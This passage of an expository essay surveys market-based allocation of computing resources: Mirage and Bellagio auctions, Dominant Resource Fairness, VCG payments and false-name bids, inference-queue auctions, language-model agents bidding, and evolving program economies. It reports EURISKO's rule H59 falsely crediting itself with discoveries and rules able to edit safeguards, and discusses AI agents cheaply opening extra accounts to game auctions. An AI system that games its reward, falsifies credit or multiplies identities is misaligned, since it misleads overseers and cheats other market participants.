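Nobody measured whether Mirage did better than a queue. AuYoung and colleagues explain that they could not replay the recorded bids through another scheduler, because the auction had led users to withdraw, repeat or never submit requests. Mirage's continued use when they wrote in 2008 does not show that users preferred it, because it was the only way to get a node.

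Bellagio, built by much the same team, let users buy extra processor time on PlanetLab, a worldwide pool of research machines where everyone already got an equal share for free. A user who bought all the extra time Bellagio offered on a machine with *n* active users would receive 3/(*n* + 2) of the processor instead of 1/*n*. With ten users, the share would rise from 10% to 25%.

Bellagio opened in February 2005 and attracted 23 bids from 13 organisations before the team took it offline that summer. Many experiments were short of memory or disk bandwidth, so extra processor time helped them little. Users also had to wait for an auction that ran every four hours. Even in Mirage, which ran its auction every hour, about 10% of bids came from users who could not wait that long. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, a later report on both systems, proposed a "buy-it-now" option for users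 willing to pay extra to avoid the uncertainty of an auction.

AuYoung and colleagues report no manipulation of Bellagio, but this is weak evidence that it was secure. Bellagio also used a greedy rule and a rolling grid, and with only 23 bids, users had hardly any competitors to outmanoeuvre.

The designers blamed Bellagio's failure on the free alternative and did not think the failure counted against markets on PlanetLab. That is a fair reading, but it leaves only Mirage to support their general claim. The evidence from Mirage shows that people will use an auction when they have to and that their needs differ. It does not show how much the auction gained by serving the more urgent needs first, or how much of that gain the gaming destroyed. A queue would have had its own problems, since users also game systems without prices.

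### Quotas, busy loops and fair shares

The slides for the paper *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) describe a cloud provider whose customers processed data in two stages, a "map" stage that works on each piece of the data and a "reduce" stage that combines the results. The provider set a separate quota for each stage. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they ran their map work in the slots meant for reduce work.

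In the second example, a search company wanted to reserve dedicated machines for users who needed them, so it gave them to users who could keep them busy, for instance at 80% of capacity. Users responded by adding busy loops, code that occupies the processor without doing useful work, so the rule rewarded people for wasting machines.

The slides name neither company and give no numbers, so they show that such gaming happened but not how common it was. They also show why a price can help, since a busy loop costs its owner nothing when machines are free, and charging for every processor-hour gives the owner a reason to stop it.

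Ghodsi and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to lie without using prices. Their rule, Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF), gives users equal shares of their dominant resources. A user's dominant resource is the one for which they take the largest fraction of the cluster's supply.

The slides illustrate it with a cluster of 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory, shared by users 1 and 2, here called Ann and Ben. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so her dominant resource is memory. Each of Ben's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so his dominant resource is processors. DRF lets Ann run three tasks, which take 12 of the 18 gigabytes, and Ben run two, which take 6 of the 9 processors. Each gets two thirds of their dominant resource, and no processors are left.

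Suppose Ben claims that each of his tasks needs 2 gigabytes of memory instead of 1. His dominant share is still two thirds and processors still run out first, so he gets the same 6 processors and extra memory he can't use. If he claims 4 processors per task instead of 3, he still gets 6 processors but only 1.5 gigabytes, enough for one and a half tasks instead of two.

The first lie does work in a market. Ghodsi and colleagues compare DRF with a system that gives every user an equal share of each resource and lets them trade at competitive prices. When Ben is honest, he gets 55% of the processors and Ann gets 91% of the memory. When he falsely claims to need 2 gigabytes per task, his share of the processors rises to 60% and her share of the memory falls to 80%.

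DRF became a standard rule for sharing clusters. It is strategyproof, so no user can gain by misreporting the resources their tasks need. According to *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026), this guarantee assumes that each user needs resources in fixed proportions and that the system can divide the resources as finely as it likes. The guarantee also doesn't cover urgency, because users never report it.

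*Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) shows that DRF's guarantee that users cannot gain by lying can fail when tasks are indivisible, as real tasks are. Suppose a cluster has room for four identical tasks. If two users report honestly, each runs two. If one user claims that each of their tasks needs three times as much as it does, DRF gives each user one task, which fills the cluster. The liar then has enough resources to run three tasks, while the honest user can run only one.

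Inflating a request works because DRF always serves the user with the smallest share next, however large the request. A bigger cluster doesn't prevent this if the user can inflate the request to match. A cap on task size would limit the exaggeration, but Metin objects that it would also exclude people whose tasks really are larger than the cap.

Needs also change over time. A scheduler that applies DRF afresh at every moment ignores how much each user has already received, so the totals can become very unequal. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2021), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, study a version that takes past allocations into account, where a user can sometimes gain by asking for too little now to have a stronger claim later. With a single resource, this lie can increase a user's total by at most 50%, and in some cases it adds about 41%. To benefit,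 a user has to know what everyone will want in future, and a wrong guess can leave the user worse off.

Even where the assumptions hold, making a rule strategyproof can reduce the total benefit to users. Lou and Luo compare the total benefit under a rule with the highest total possible under an allocation that is fair by their definition. They prove that with *m* types of resource, where *m* is at least three, no deterministic strategyproof rule that leaves everyone at least as well off as an equal split can guarantee more than 1/*m* of that highest total. For processors, memory and bandwidth, the limit is one third. With two types, they found a strategyproof rule that comes closer to the highest total as the number of users grows.

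*An Efficient and Fair Multi-Resource Allocation Mechanism for Heterogeneous Servers* (2017) leaves out strategyproofness to avoid this drawback, on the grounds that the users of many private clusters cooperate. Mirage gives reason to doubt that such cooperation will last when machines are scarce. Ng describes its users as a fairly close community in which most people knew one another, but after a few gained an edge by gaming the auction, many others began to do the same.

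## Payments that reward honest bidding, and bids under false names

VCG payments do for bundles what the second-price auction does for a single item: they set each winner's price from the other bidders' bids. The initials stand for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, who developed the idea between 1961 and 1973. The auctioneer finds the set of compatible bids with the highest total, *W*, and charges each winner *i*

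*pᵢ* = *W*₋ᵢ − (*W* − *bᵢ*)

*bᵢ* is the winner's own bid, so *W* − *bᵢ* is the total of the other winning bids. *W*₋ᵢ is the highest total the auctioneer could have reached without this bidder. The payment is therefore the loss the winner causes everyone else.

Suppose Arden bids $60 for one machine, Birch bids $55 for another, and Cole bids $100 for the two together. Arden and Birch win with a total of $115. Without Arden, the best total would be Cole's $100, so Arden pays $100 − $55 = $45. Birch pays $100 − $60 = $40.

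Honesty is Arden's best strategy. Its profit is its true value *v* minus its payment, which equals *v* + (*W* − *bᵢ*) − *W*₋ᵢ. Arden cannot change the last term, because the auctioneer calculates it without Arden's bid. Arden therefore wants the allocation with the highest sum of its true value and the other bids, while the auctioneer picks the one with the highest sum of Arden's stated value and the other bids. If Arden states its true value, the auctioneer picks the allocation Arden wants, whether or not the others are honest.

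The seller collects $85 in this example, although Cole offered $100. Bidders can exploit that gap.

### Exact clearing, shortcuts and waiting

The auctioneer has to find the best allocation once to choose the winners, then once more for each winner, leaving that winner out, to set the prices. Ng and colleagues point out that both problems are NP-hard when bidders bid on bundles, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

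Mirage's greedy rule, which ranks bids by price per unit, shows why VCG payments need the exact search. Suppose two machines are available. Arden needs one and values it at $6, while Birch needs both and values the pair at $10. Arden bids $6 a machine and Birch bids $5, so the greedy rule serves Arden and Birch gets nothing. The VCG formula then charges Arden the $10 that Birch lost for a machine Arden values at $6, so Arden would have done better to bid $4 and lose.

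The payment rule of Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham repairs this by charging Arden $5, which is Birch's rate and also the lowest bid with which Arden would still have won. Arden's bid now affects only whether it wins, as in a second-price auction, so bidding honestly is again its best strategy. The rule doesn't change the greedy allocation, so a $6 job still runs in place of a $10 job.

The repair works only if each bidder wants one particular bundle. Suppose two machines are for sale. Arden can use one or both and values each at $6, while Birch wants one and values it at $5. If Arden asks for both, it shuts Birch out and pays $5 × 2 = $10, for a profit of $2. If Arden hides half its demand and asks for one, it pays nothing because it shuts nobody out, and its profit rises to $6. Under exact VCG payments, Arden would pay $5 for both machines and make $7, so it would have no reason to hide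 its demand.

Bidders can also gain by waiting for a later auction. Suppose Arden would pay $100 for a slot tonight or tomorrow, and each night's slot is sold in a second-price auction. The best rival bid tonight is Birch's $80, and Arden expects tomorrow's to be $30. Arden would gain $20 by winning tonight and $70 by winning tomorrow. Waiting does no harm if Arden's job can wait and Birch's cannot. But if a rival bids $120 tomorrow, Arden gets nothing, and tonight's slot will have gone to Birch's less valuable job.

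Virtual Worlds, which keeps tracking prices after a user wins, removes the reason to guess. Arden wins tonight and pays $30. The other approach Ng and colleagues considered was to drop scheduled auctions and decide on each bid as it arrives. In 2005, such designs existed only for sales without bundles.

### One bidder under two names

Everything so far assumes that each bidder uses one name. Suppose X bids $10 for items A and B together and has no use for either alone. Y values each item at $4 and the pair at $8. The table shows what Y can do under exact VCG payments.

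| Y's bids | Result | Y's profit | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 for the pair (honest) | X wins and pays $8 | $0 | $8 |
| $11 for the pair | Y wins and pays $10 | −$2 | $10 |
| $9 for A and $9 for B, under two names | Y wins both and pays $1 + $1 | $6 | $2 |
| $10 for A and $10 for B, under two names | Y wins both and pays nothing | $8 | $0 |

In the third row, the two names bid $18 in total and beat X. Without the first name, the best total would be X's $10. The second name accounts for $9 of the winning total, so Y pays $10 − $9 = $1 under the first name and, by the same calculation, $1 under the second. The formula counts Y's other bid when it calculates each payment, so it never charges Y the full $10 for shutting X out.

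The attack can backfire. If a third bidder had offered $8 for A alone, Y would have paid $8 for A and $1 for B, a total of $9 for a pair worth $8. But an agent that can see earlier winning bids, as Mirage's users could, can judge when such a rival is unlikely.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) showed in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that a bidder who would have won anyway can also save money by splitting its bid between two names. In their example, a bidder who values each of two items at 7 faces a rival who bids 12 for the pair. The bidder pays 12 for both items if it uses one name, but only 10 (5 per item) if it uses two.

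They also proved that no combinatorial auction can always give the items to the bidders who value them most and also make honest bidding under one name the best strategy. The numbers in the table are enough to follow the proof.

Two real bidders each want one item and value it at $9, while X bids $10 for the pair. An efficient auction must give the items to those two bidders. Either could claim a value just above $1 and still win, because that claim plus the other's $9 would exceed X's bid. No honest bidder can owe more than its bid, so the auction can't charge either of them much more than $1, or that bidder would make the lower claim instead.

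If a single bidder who values each item at $9 replaces the pair of bidders, it must also get both items for about $2, or it would gain by bidding under two names. But then Y, who values each item at $4, can claim to value each at $9 and buy both for about $2. If Y bid honestly, an efficient auction would sell both items to X, so Y gains by lying. The two requirements therefore contradict each other.

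Yokoo and colleagues proved that bidders in a VCG auction never gain by using false names if a newcomer adds less to the total value the more bidders are already there. This condition holds for identical units when each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. An auction of interchangeable GPU-hours for small independent jobs would meet the condition, but a training run that needs eight GPUs at once can violate it.

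*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* shows that a bidder cannot gain from using false names if the combined valuation of all the other bidders has diminishing returns. X's all-or-nothing bid violates this condition. The paper also gives an example in which each rival's valuation has diminishing returns but their combined valuation does not, so an operator cannot certify an auction by inspecting bidders one at a time.

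### Auctions that resist false names

The simplest defence is to sell everything as one bundle in a second-price auction. Bidders then gain nothing by splitting a bid across false names, but the sale doesn't serve anyone who wants only one item. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol against False-name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) describes the Leveled Division Set protocol, a less wasteful design that uses reserve prices.

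To sell two items, the auctioneer announces a reserve price for each. If at least two bidders value the pair at no less than the sum of the reserves, the auctioneer sells the items only as a pair, at the second-highest bid. If none does, the auctioneer sells the items separately, each for at least its reserve. If exactly one does, that bidder takes whichever of these two sales suits it better, and nobody else gets anything.

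This stops Y. With reserves of $4 each, X's $10 bid exceeds the $8 total, so the auctioneer sells only the pair, and X wins it. With reserves of $6 each, no bid for the pair reaches the $12 total, so the auctioneer sells the items separately, and Y's two names pay $6 each for a pair worth $8 to Y. But with the higher reserves, neither X nor Y can buy anything if Y bids honestly.

To measure the loss, Yokoo and colleagues simulated 100 auctions of two items among ten bidders. When about half the bidders needed both items and the rest wanted either one, the best possible allocation was worth 1.79 on average, and always selling the items as a pair yielded 1.66, or 7% less. When 70% of bidders wanted either item, the figures were 1.78 and 1.50, a loss of 16%. The new protocol did better than always selling the pair, provided the reserve prices were right. The simulation covered the whole range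 of reserve prices, but an operator has to choose them before seeing the bids.

*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, an auction of *m* items that resists false names can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible total value. The limit is two thirds for two items and about 22% for eight. The paper also cites a result that plain VCG can keep a reasonable share of the total value even with false names, if bidders know each other's values and settle into stable strategies. An operator might therefore do better to tolerate some false names than to adopt a rule that excludes them all.

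Double auctions have a comparable defence. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2005) designed a double auction in which a threshold price helps control the number and prices of trades, so that neither buyers nor sellers gain from using extra names.

### What copying does to the price of an identity

Yokoo and colleagues called false-name bidding a restricted form of collusion that is easier than other forms, because the bidder doesn't have to find and persuade a partner. They noted that another e-mail address is cheap, but in 2002 someone still had to place the bids under the second name. A company with an AI agent can start another copy, give it another account and have it bid at different times, for little more than the cost of running the model.

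Copying an agent does not make a verified company registration or a funded bank account cheaper, so the market's entry requirements would set most of the price of an identity. In the example above, Y gains $6 from one extra name. If Y can use that name in a hundred similar auctions, it has to cost more than $600 to deter Y, and an honest newcomer has to pay the same fee.

The rule has to apply to the owner, because checking that each agent is a distinct program would not help. Two companies may each use a copy of the same model, which makes the copies separate bidders, and one company may bid through two different models.

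An agent that can abandon accounts can also exploit the auction by withdrawing bids. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies bidders who withdraw some of their false names after learning the allocation and the payments. Suppose Z wants only item A, which it values at $4, and X bids $10 for A and B together. Z bids $4 for A under one name and $10 for B under another. Both bids win, and Z owes nothing under the first name and $6 under the second. Z would lose money if it honoured both bids, but if it abandons the second name, it keeps A for free and B goes unsold. A deposit covering the bid would remove this profit.

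### Bidding for a place in a model's queue

*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) applies VCG payments to language model answers, the service AI agents buy most. When requests exceed capacity, most large providers sell priority through two or three fixed-price tiers. The proposed auction instead lets users bid for each request. In each bid, the user states how much they value moving the request from the back of the queue to the front, and moving it halfway counts for half as much.

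Serving the highest bids first would slow the system down. A model stores intermediate results as it reads a prompt, and another request that opens with the same text can reuse them while they remain in memory. Switching between unrelated requests pushes these results out. The auction therefore keeps requests with a shared opening together and uses bids only to order the groups and the subgroups within them. At each level, the group with the highest average bid goes first. Harris and colleagues prove that this gives the highest total value of any order that keeps the groups intact, and at least half the value of the best possible order.

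To calculate a user's payment, the software sets that user's bids to zero but leaves the requests in the queue. The auction measures a request's priority by the share of the queue behind it, so removing a user's requests could lower the priority of the others and result in the provider paying some users. A shortcut finds all the payments without repeating the full calculation for each user.

Harris and colleagues tested the auction with a 32-billion-parameter model on one H100 and a queue of 1,024 requests. Compared with an order that kept the groups together but ignored bids, the auction raised the total value to users by 12% to 18.6% when values were independent, and by up to 100% when they were not. Memory reuse and average waiting time hardly changed. The auction achieved about 80% of the value of sorting purely by bid, but sorting that way made the average wait for a first token up to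 12 times as long. The auction's gain also depended on how many requests it considered together. In one test, the gain was 12% with all 1,024 requests and 1% in batches of 32.

These figures measure the scheduling and provide little evidence about incentives. The values were synthetic, and the simulated users were assumed to bid truthfully. The paper also presents an automatic bidder for users with a budget, which scales all the user's bids down when spending is ahead of target and up when it is behind. When such bidders competed, the total value fell by about 10% on average.

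Harris and colleagues leave protection against collusion to future work, but a single user with two accounts can already exploit the payment rule. Suppose a user has two requests about one long document and bids $12 for each, while other customers have three requests about another document and bid $5 for each. The user's two requests go first. If the user bids from one account, they pay for holding the other three requests back by two places each. In a queue of five, each place is worth a quarter of the delayed request's bid, or $1.25, so the user pays 3 × 2 × $1.25 = $7.50.

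Now suppose the user sends the two requests from separate accounts. When the software sets one account's bid to zero, the group's average falls to $6, which is still above $5. The other customers would not have moved up, so neither account pays for delaying them. One account pays $3 for being ahead of the other, which pays nothing. By bidding honestly in everything but the name, the user gets the same service for $3 instead of $7.50.

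### Language models in a second-price auction

A strategyproof rule helps only if the bidder recognises that honesty is its best strategy. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested this with auctions among three language-model agents. Each agent was told its own value, a whole number of dollars from 0 to 49, and bid once under second-price rules. In a second format, the price rose in 50-cent steps and the agent only had to say whether to stay in. Its best strategy was to leave when the price reached its value. The table gives the average difference between bid and value.

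| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models underbid on average, whereas people in such experiments usually overbid. The models' most common written plan was to bid just under the value to keep a profit margin, which may explain the underbidding. That plan makes sense in a first-price auction. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the first, second or third price.

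Agents bid more accurately when their instructions explained that a bid determines whether the agent wins, not what it pays. The average error, counting both overbids and underbids, fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking agents to think about their opponents' bids raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. Although the explanation improved the bids, none of the 600 plans the agents wrote after reading it repeated the point. An operator therefore cannot tell from an agent's stated reasoning whether it will bid well.

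Zhu and colleagues chose those models because they still made mistakes. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid an average of only 3 cents away from their values. But when the researchers described the same payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of these plans, the model correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction, although this was not a first-price auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. A marketplace could change what some agents bid by rewording the description of the payment on its help page.

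Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a sealed-bid auction with messages designed for Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced for delegation and negotiation between agents. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and each of two models played 30 auctions. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid exactly 90 every time. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid exactly 90 only once, and winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

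The right agent won all 60 auctions, so an operator that looked only at the allocation would have seen no difference between the models. This was largely because the values were far apart. A bid of 75 still beats an honest bid of 65, but it would have lost to a rival's bid of 80.

Both experiments gave the agent its value and let it bid under only one name. They show that capable models can find the honest strategy when the rules are clear, but they did not test whether a model told to maximise profit would open a second account.

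### Misinforming one's own bidder

When an agent learns to bid from experience, its owner may gain by lying to it. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies agents that track what each possible bid would have earned in past auctions and shift towards the bids that would have earned the most. Advertisers use similar software, often supplied by the platform that sells the advertising.

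In one simulation, two such agents bid against each other in a long series of second-price auctions, with values of 1 and 0.5. The first agent almost always won, but it paid only 0.27 on average, not 0.5. The losing agent earned zero whatever it bid, so it had no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1. Its bids, which set the winner's price, stayed scattered across the whole range.

This makes exaggeration profitable. Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and the rival values it at 0.5. If the user tells its agent the truth, the agent loses every auction. If the user claims a value of 1, the agent wins almost every time and pays about 0.27, for an average profit of about 0.13. The item then goes to the user who values it less, even though each agent faithfully pursues the value it was given.

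Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, for a broad class of learning agents in a first-price auction, if the bids settle into a stable pattern, the agent with the higher value wins and pays about the second-highest value. Users then have nothing to gain by misinforming their agents. In a second-price auction, users of learning agents can gain by misinforming them, even though that auction has the stronger theoretical guarantee that honest bidding is optimal.

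Kolumbus and Nisan acknowledge that the effect should be smaller with many bidders whose values change from one auction to the next. It could be larger if the agents can pay one another. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that side payments between learning agents could reduce the seller's revenue in a second-price auction to zero.

The problem also arises outside auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, consider two firms whose learning agents decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each earns 1/36. If one firm claims a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the rival has the same incentive to lie. When each firm's claim is the best response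 to the other's, both claim a cost of 2/5, overproduce, and earn only 1/50 each.

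## Credits and budgets

Every payment rule described so far depends on bidders preferring to keep their money rather than spend it. Mirage's credits could buy only time on sensor nodes, so a student about to graduate with 800 credits could have bid them all on a trivial experiment and lost nothing. A second-price rule would not have helped, because it gives bidders a reason to bid honestly only if they have another use for their credits.

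Money in a computing market has to limit demand by leaving whoever buys tonight's slot with less to spend on tomorrow's. It also has to show how much buyers value each slot, as when a lab offers 50 credits for tonight and 5 for tomorrow. Finally, it has to give the owners of machines a reason to supply them. Virtual currencies do this poorly. Shneidman and colleagues point out that a closed currency rewards suppliers only if they have a use for it, and many institutions on shared networks such as PlanetLab were light users.

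Designers have mostly chosen virtual currencies because users can join without paying and mistakes cost nobody real money. Mirage, for example, was a free service for researchers, so charging real money was impractical.

### Starvation, depletion and inflation

Shneidman and colleagues name three ways a virtual currency can fail. To see how they work, suppose ten labs start with 100 credits each and share 100 machine-hours a week. At the end of each week, the operator divides the credits it collected equally among the labs. If the labs spend all 1,000 credits on the 100 hours, each hour costs 10 credits.

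Starvation happens when heavy users run out of credits. Suppose a lab spends all 100 of its credits on routine tests on Monday. On Thursday it needs to run an urgent experiment but cannot bid, so another lab gets the machines for 5 credits and runs a job that could have waited. A budget is meant to restrain heavy users, so this is a failure only if the market was meant to serve the most urgent job.

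Depletion happens when users leave with unspent credits or hoard them. Suppose two labs close with 150 credits each and a third saves up 300. The other seven now have 400 credits between them. If the operator keeps a reserve price of 10 credits an hour, they can buy only 40 of the 100 hours, and the machines sit idle for the rest. If the price falls to 4, the machines stay busy, but the hoarder can return, bid slightly more than 4 and take 74 hours in a single week.

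Inflation happens when new users arrive with starting credit. If ten more labs join with 100 credits each, there are 2,000 credits to spend on the same 100 hours, and the price doubles to 20. A lab that had saved 100 credits for a ten-hour experiment can now buy only five hours. Some of this increase reflects real scarcity because more labs want the machines, but the price would also rise if the newcomers were fake accounts. If one of the original ten labs opened five extra accounts, it would hold 600 of 1,500 credits, or 40% instead of 10%.

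### Mirage's shares and savings tax

Mirage gave each account a starting balance, called its baseline, and a number of shares. After each auction, a central bank collected the winning bids and divided them among the accounts in proportion to their shares. According to Ng, outside projects had 1,000 shares and a baseline of 1,000 credits, and Intel's two internal projects had 2,000 of each.

The sharing was meant to reward projects that stayed away at busy times, leaving them more to spend when the rush was over, and to penalise those that didn't. If all 18 registered projects had accounts, there were 20,000 shares in total, and a winning bid of 1,000 credits would have paid 50 credits to each outside project and 100 to each internal one.

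The savings tax was meant to stop idle projects from holding large balances. Every four hours, the bank took 5% of the savings of any account above its baseline and distributed those credits by shares. If the tax applied only to the part above the baseline, a project with 1,000 extra credits and no new income would have had 488 left after 56 hours and 116 after a week. The deadlines for SIGCOMM and SenSys were 59 days apart, so no project could have saved for one by skipping the other.

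An administrator chose these numbers so that an empty account would recover half its balance within a few days and all of it in a week. This limited starvation, but the recovery depended on other projects' spending and savings, which were a project's only source of income.

The sharing rewards a project for saving credits, but the tax penalises it for saving them too long, so a project above its baseline has some reason to bid for nodes it hardly needs. The sharing also gives bidders a discount. In Ng's illustration, one account holds 80% of the shares and another holds 20%. If each receives its part of every payment, including its own, the first gets back 80 of every 100 credits it bids and the second gets back 20. In the deployed system, the discount would have been about 5% for outside projects and 10% for internal ones.

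The bids of 2 April are weak evidence that the sharing worked as intended. As an outside project, U2 started with 1,000 credits, yet it bid 1,590 just before the SenSys deadline. The extra credits presumably came from other projects' spending. There is no such evidence for the tax, because Ng's team did not properly collect the data needed to compare tax rates.

Ng later simulated groups of ten bidders under several policies. Bidders who spent greedily had to lower their bids as their balances shrank. In one test with four strategies, the population settled on a mix in which 30% based their bids on their own values, 70% based them on prices, and nobody bid greedily. A policy that encouraged active bidding did well at getting machines to the users who valued them most. But if such a policy pays people for bidding, it gives them a reason to place pointless bids. The results are also limited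 because Ng's bidders could choose only from a short list of strategies.

### Google's budget dollars

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experimental market inside Google. Engineering teams received "budget dollars" and used them to trade quotas, which are long-term rights to processors, memory and disk in particular clusters. Teams could buy quota from one another or from the company and sell quota they no longer wanted.

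A team's bid listed the bundles it would accept and the most it would pay for any one of them. For example, it could ask for processors, memory and disk together, in either of two clusters. The software then ran a simulated clock auction:

1. Each resource in each cluster starts at its reserve price.
2. A program acting for each team picks the cheapest bundle on the team's list, or drops out if that bundle costs more than the team's limit.
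3. The software adds up the requests and raises the price of every resource for which demand exceeds supply.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no resource is short, and every winner pays the same price per unit.

The reserve price was the resource's real cost multiplied by a weight that rose with use. If a unit of processing cost 10 budget dollars, the reserve might be 15 in a crowded cluster and 8 in an emptier one. Google's researchers chose this auction over VCG payments because it was fast and gave everyone a single price. With around 100 bidders and 100 resources, it took a few minutes. But it does not search for the most valuable allocation, and it may never finish if some teams want to buy and sell in the same bid.

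Google held six auctions over several months. Most successful bids were for resources in underused clusters, and most successful offers came from teams in crowded ones. Some large teams sold their quota where prices were high and moved, while others paid a large premium to stay. This is good evidence that prices influenced where teams ran their work and that some teams could move more easily than others, a difference a central planner would have struggled to discover. Stokely and colleagues also report a significant improvement in overall utilisation, but the trades alone don't show how large it was.

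The table gives the gap between what winners bid and what they paid in the last three auctions, as a percentage of the price.

| Auction | Median gap | Mean gap | Trades settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92% | 6.14% | 58.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 20.78% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 2.02% | 50.0% |

Teams were clearly learning to predict prices, helped by the provisional prices that the website displayed during bidding. A bid that matches the expected price reveals little about how much the team would have paid, so bids became less informative about value as teams gained experience.

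Some early bidders offered very little, expecting to win because Google had spare machines and set no reserve prices. Later, teams began to profit from price differences between successive auctions. Google responded with a new budgeting process meant to discourage hoarding and inflated estimates of need.

A single price per unit also gives large buyers a reason to ask for fewer units than they want. Suppose two units are for sale at a reserve price of 1. One team would pay 10 for each of them, and another would pay 6 for one. If the first team asks for both, the price rises to just over 6 before the second team drops out, and the first team gains about 8. If it asks for only one, the price stays at 1 and it gains 9. A team planning to sell could also push up the reserve price by running busy loops to make its cluster look crowded. Stokely and colleagues do not report either tactic.

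### When payments decide which programs survive

Users who spent badly in Mirage and at Google had to wait. Some learning systems instead delete programs that spend badly, while successful programs produce altered copies of themselves. In these systems, any way of gaining money without doing useful work will spread, even if nobody intended to cheat.

John Holland's bucket brigade (1985) was an early system of this kind. Simple rules, each with a condition and an action, bid for the right to act. A winning rule pays its bid to the rule that acted before it, and the rule that completes the task receives the reward. The table shows a chain of three rules with a reward of 100.

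| Rule | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 from B | 20 |
| B | 30 | 60 from C | 30 |
| C | 60 | 100 as the reward | 40 |

A never receives the reward, but it profits by creating a situation that B will pay for. If C's action earns nothing, C loses 60 and, if this keeps happening, goes broke.

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) identifies a flaw in Holland's larger design. Many rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so a rule can profit just by being active when the reward arrives. For example, if four useful rules spend 22 each and share a reward of 100, each gains 3. If a fifth rule joins without contributing, each share falls to 20 and the useful rules lose 2 every time. Once they go broke, no rule will receive a reward.

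*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a similar parasite in a program, also called EURISKO, that invented and tested its own rules of thumb. The program had no auction, but it gave each rule a score, called Worth, of up to 1,000. One of the first rules it created, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat's team found that when a valuable conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

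This was hard to prevent because the rules could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguards in it. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rules could not modify it. EURISKO also had a rule to delete all machine-made rules because they were terrible, and that rule was one of the first it deleted.

### The Hayek machine

*Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) compared EURISKO, biological ecosystems and markets as ways of evolving programs more capable than people can design directly. Eric Baum used Miller and Drexler's ideas about property in his Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) tested the machine on puzzles with coloured blocks.

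In the version Baum and Durdanovic describe, one program at a time owns the whole puzzle. Each of the others computes the moves it would make, estimates the value of the result, and bids that amount, up to its total wealth. The highest bidder pays the current owner, makes its moves, and collects any reward along with the next winner's bid. Rich programs create altered copies, fund them with starting money, and take a share of their profits. The system removes a program when its wealth falls below its starting capital.

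Two conditions keep parasites out. Everything has an owner, and money is conserved, meaning that whatever one program pays, another receives. Trades are voluntary because an owner can keep the puzzle by outbidding everyone else at no cost, since it pays itself. Because money is conserved, the programs' combined gains cannot exceed the reward from outside. A newcomer can therefore profit only by increasing that reward or by taking money from programs that make bad trades, and those programs go broke.

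Suppose a bug breaks conservation by paying the seller 60 credits whenever the buyer pays 50. Two programs can then sell the puzzle back and forth, each gaining 10 credits per round trip without moving a block. When Baum and Durdanovic broke conservation in various ways, the system learned to exploit every method of creating money and stopped solving the hard problems. Removing too much money was also harmful. When the machine's small tax on computation was set too high, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs.

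Choosing the winner at random, with each bidder's chance proportional to its bid, broke the ownership condition because an owner could no longer refuse to sell. If an owner bids 90 to keep a nearly finished puzzle and an intruder bids 10, the intruder wins one time in ten, and when it wins it pays 10 for something worth 90.

Choosing winners at random made the system perform much worse. In the blocks task, the programs have to copy a coloured stack using only three other stacks, and are rewarded only if they finish correctly. The intact system solved almost all problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while other learning methods managed eight blocks at most. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. With random winners, it never got beyond stacks of six blocks, even with a hint about its progress, and made no headway on the cube.

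This is strong evidence about ownership, because the two systems were otherwise identical. But Baum and Durdanovic describe the experiments on conservation only in general terms. In all these tests, the reward came from a puzzle that the programs could not cheat on. Conserving money would not have stopped H59, which profited by falsifying the record of who had earned the reward.

### The same economy with language models

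*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the Hayek machine with language-model agents. The agents all use the same model but have different instructions, which tell each one when to bid and what to do if it wins. As in the bucket brigade, the winner pays the previous winner. Agents also pay rent between tasks, and the system replaces those whose wealth falls below zero.

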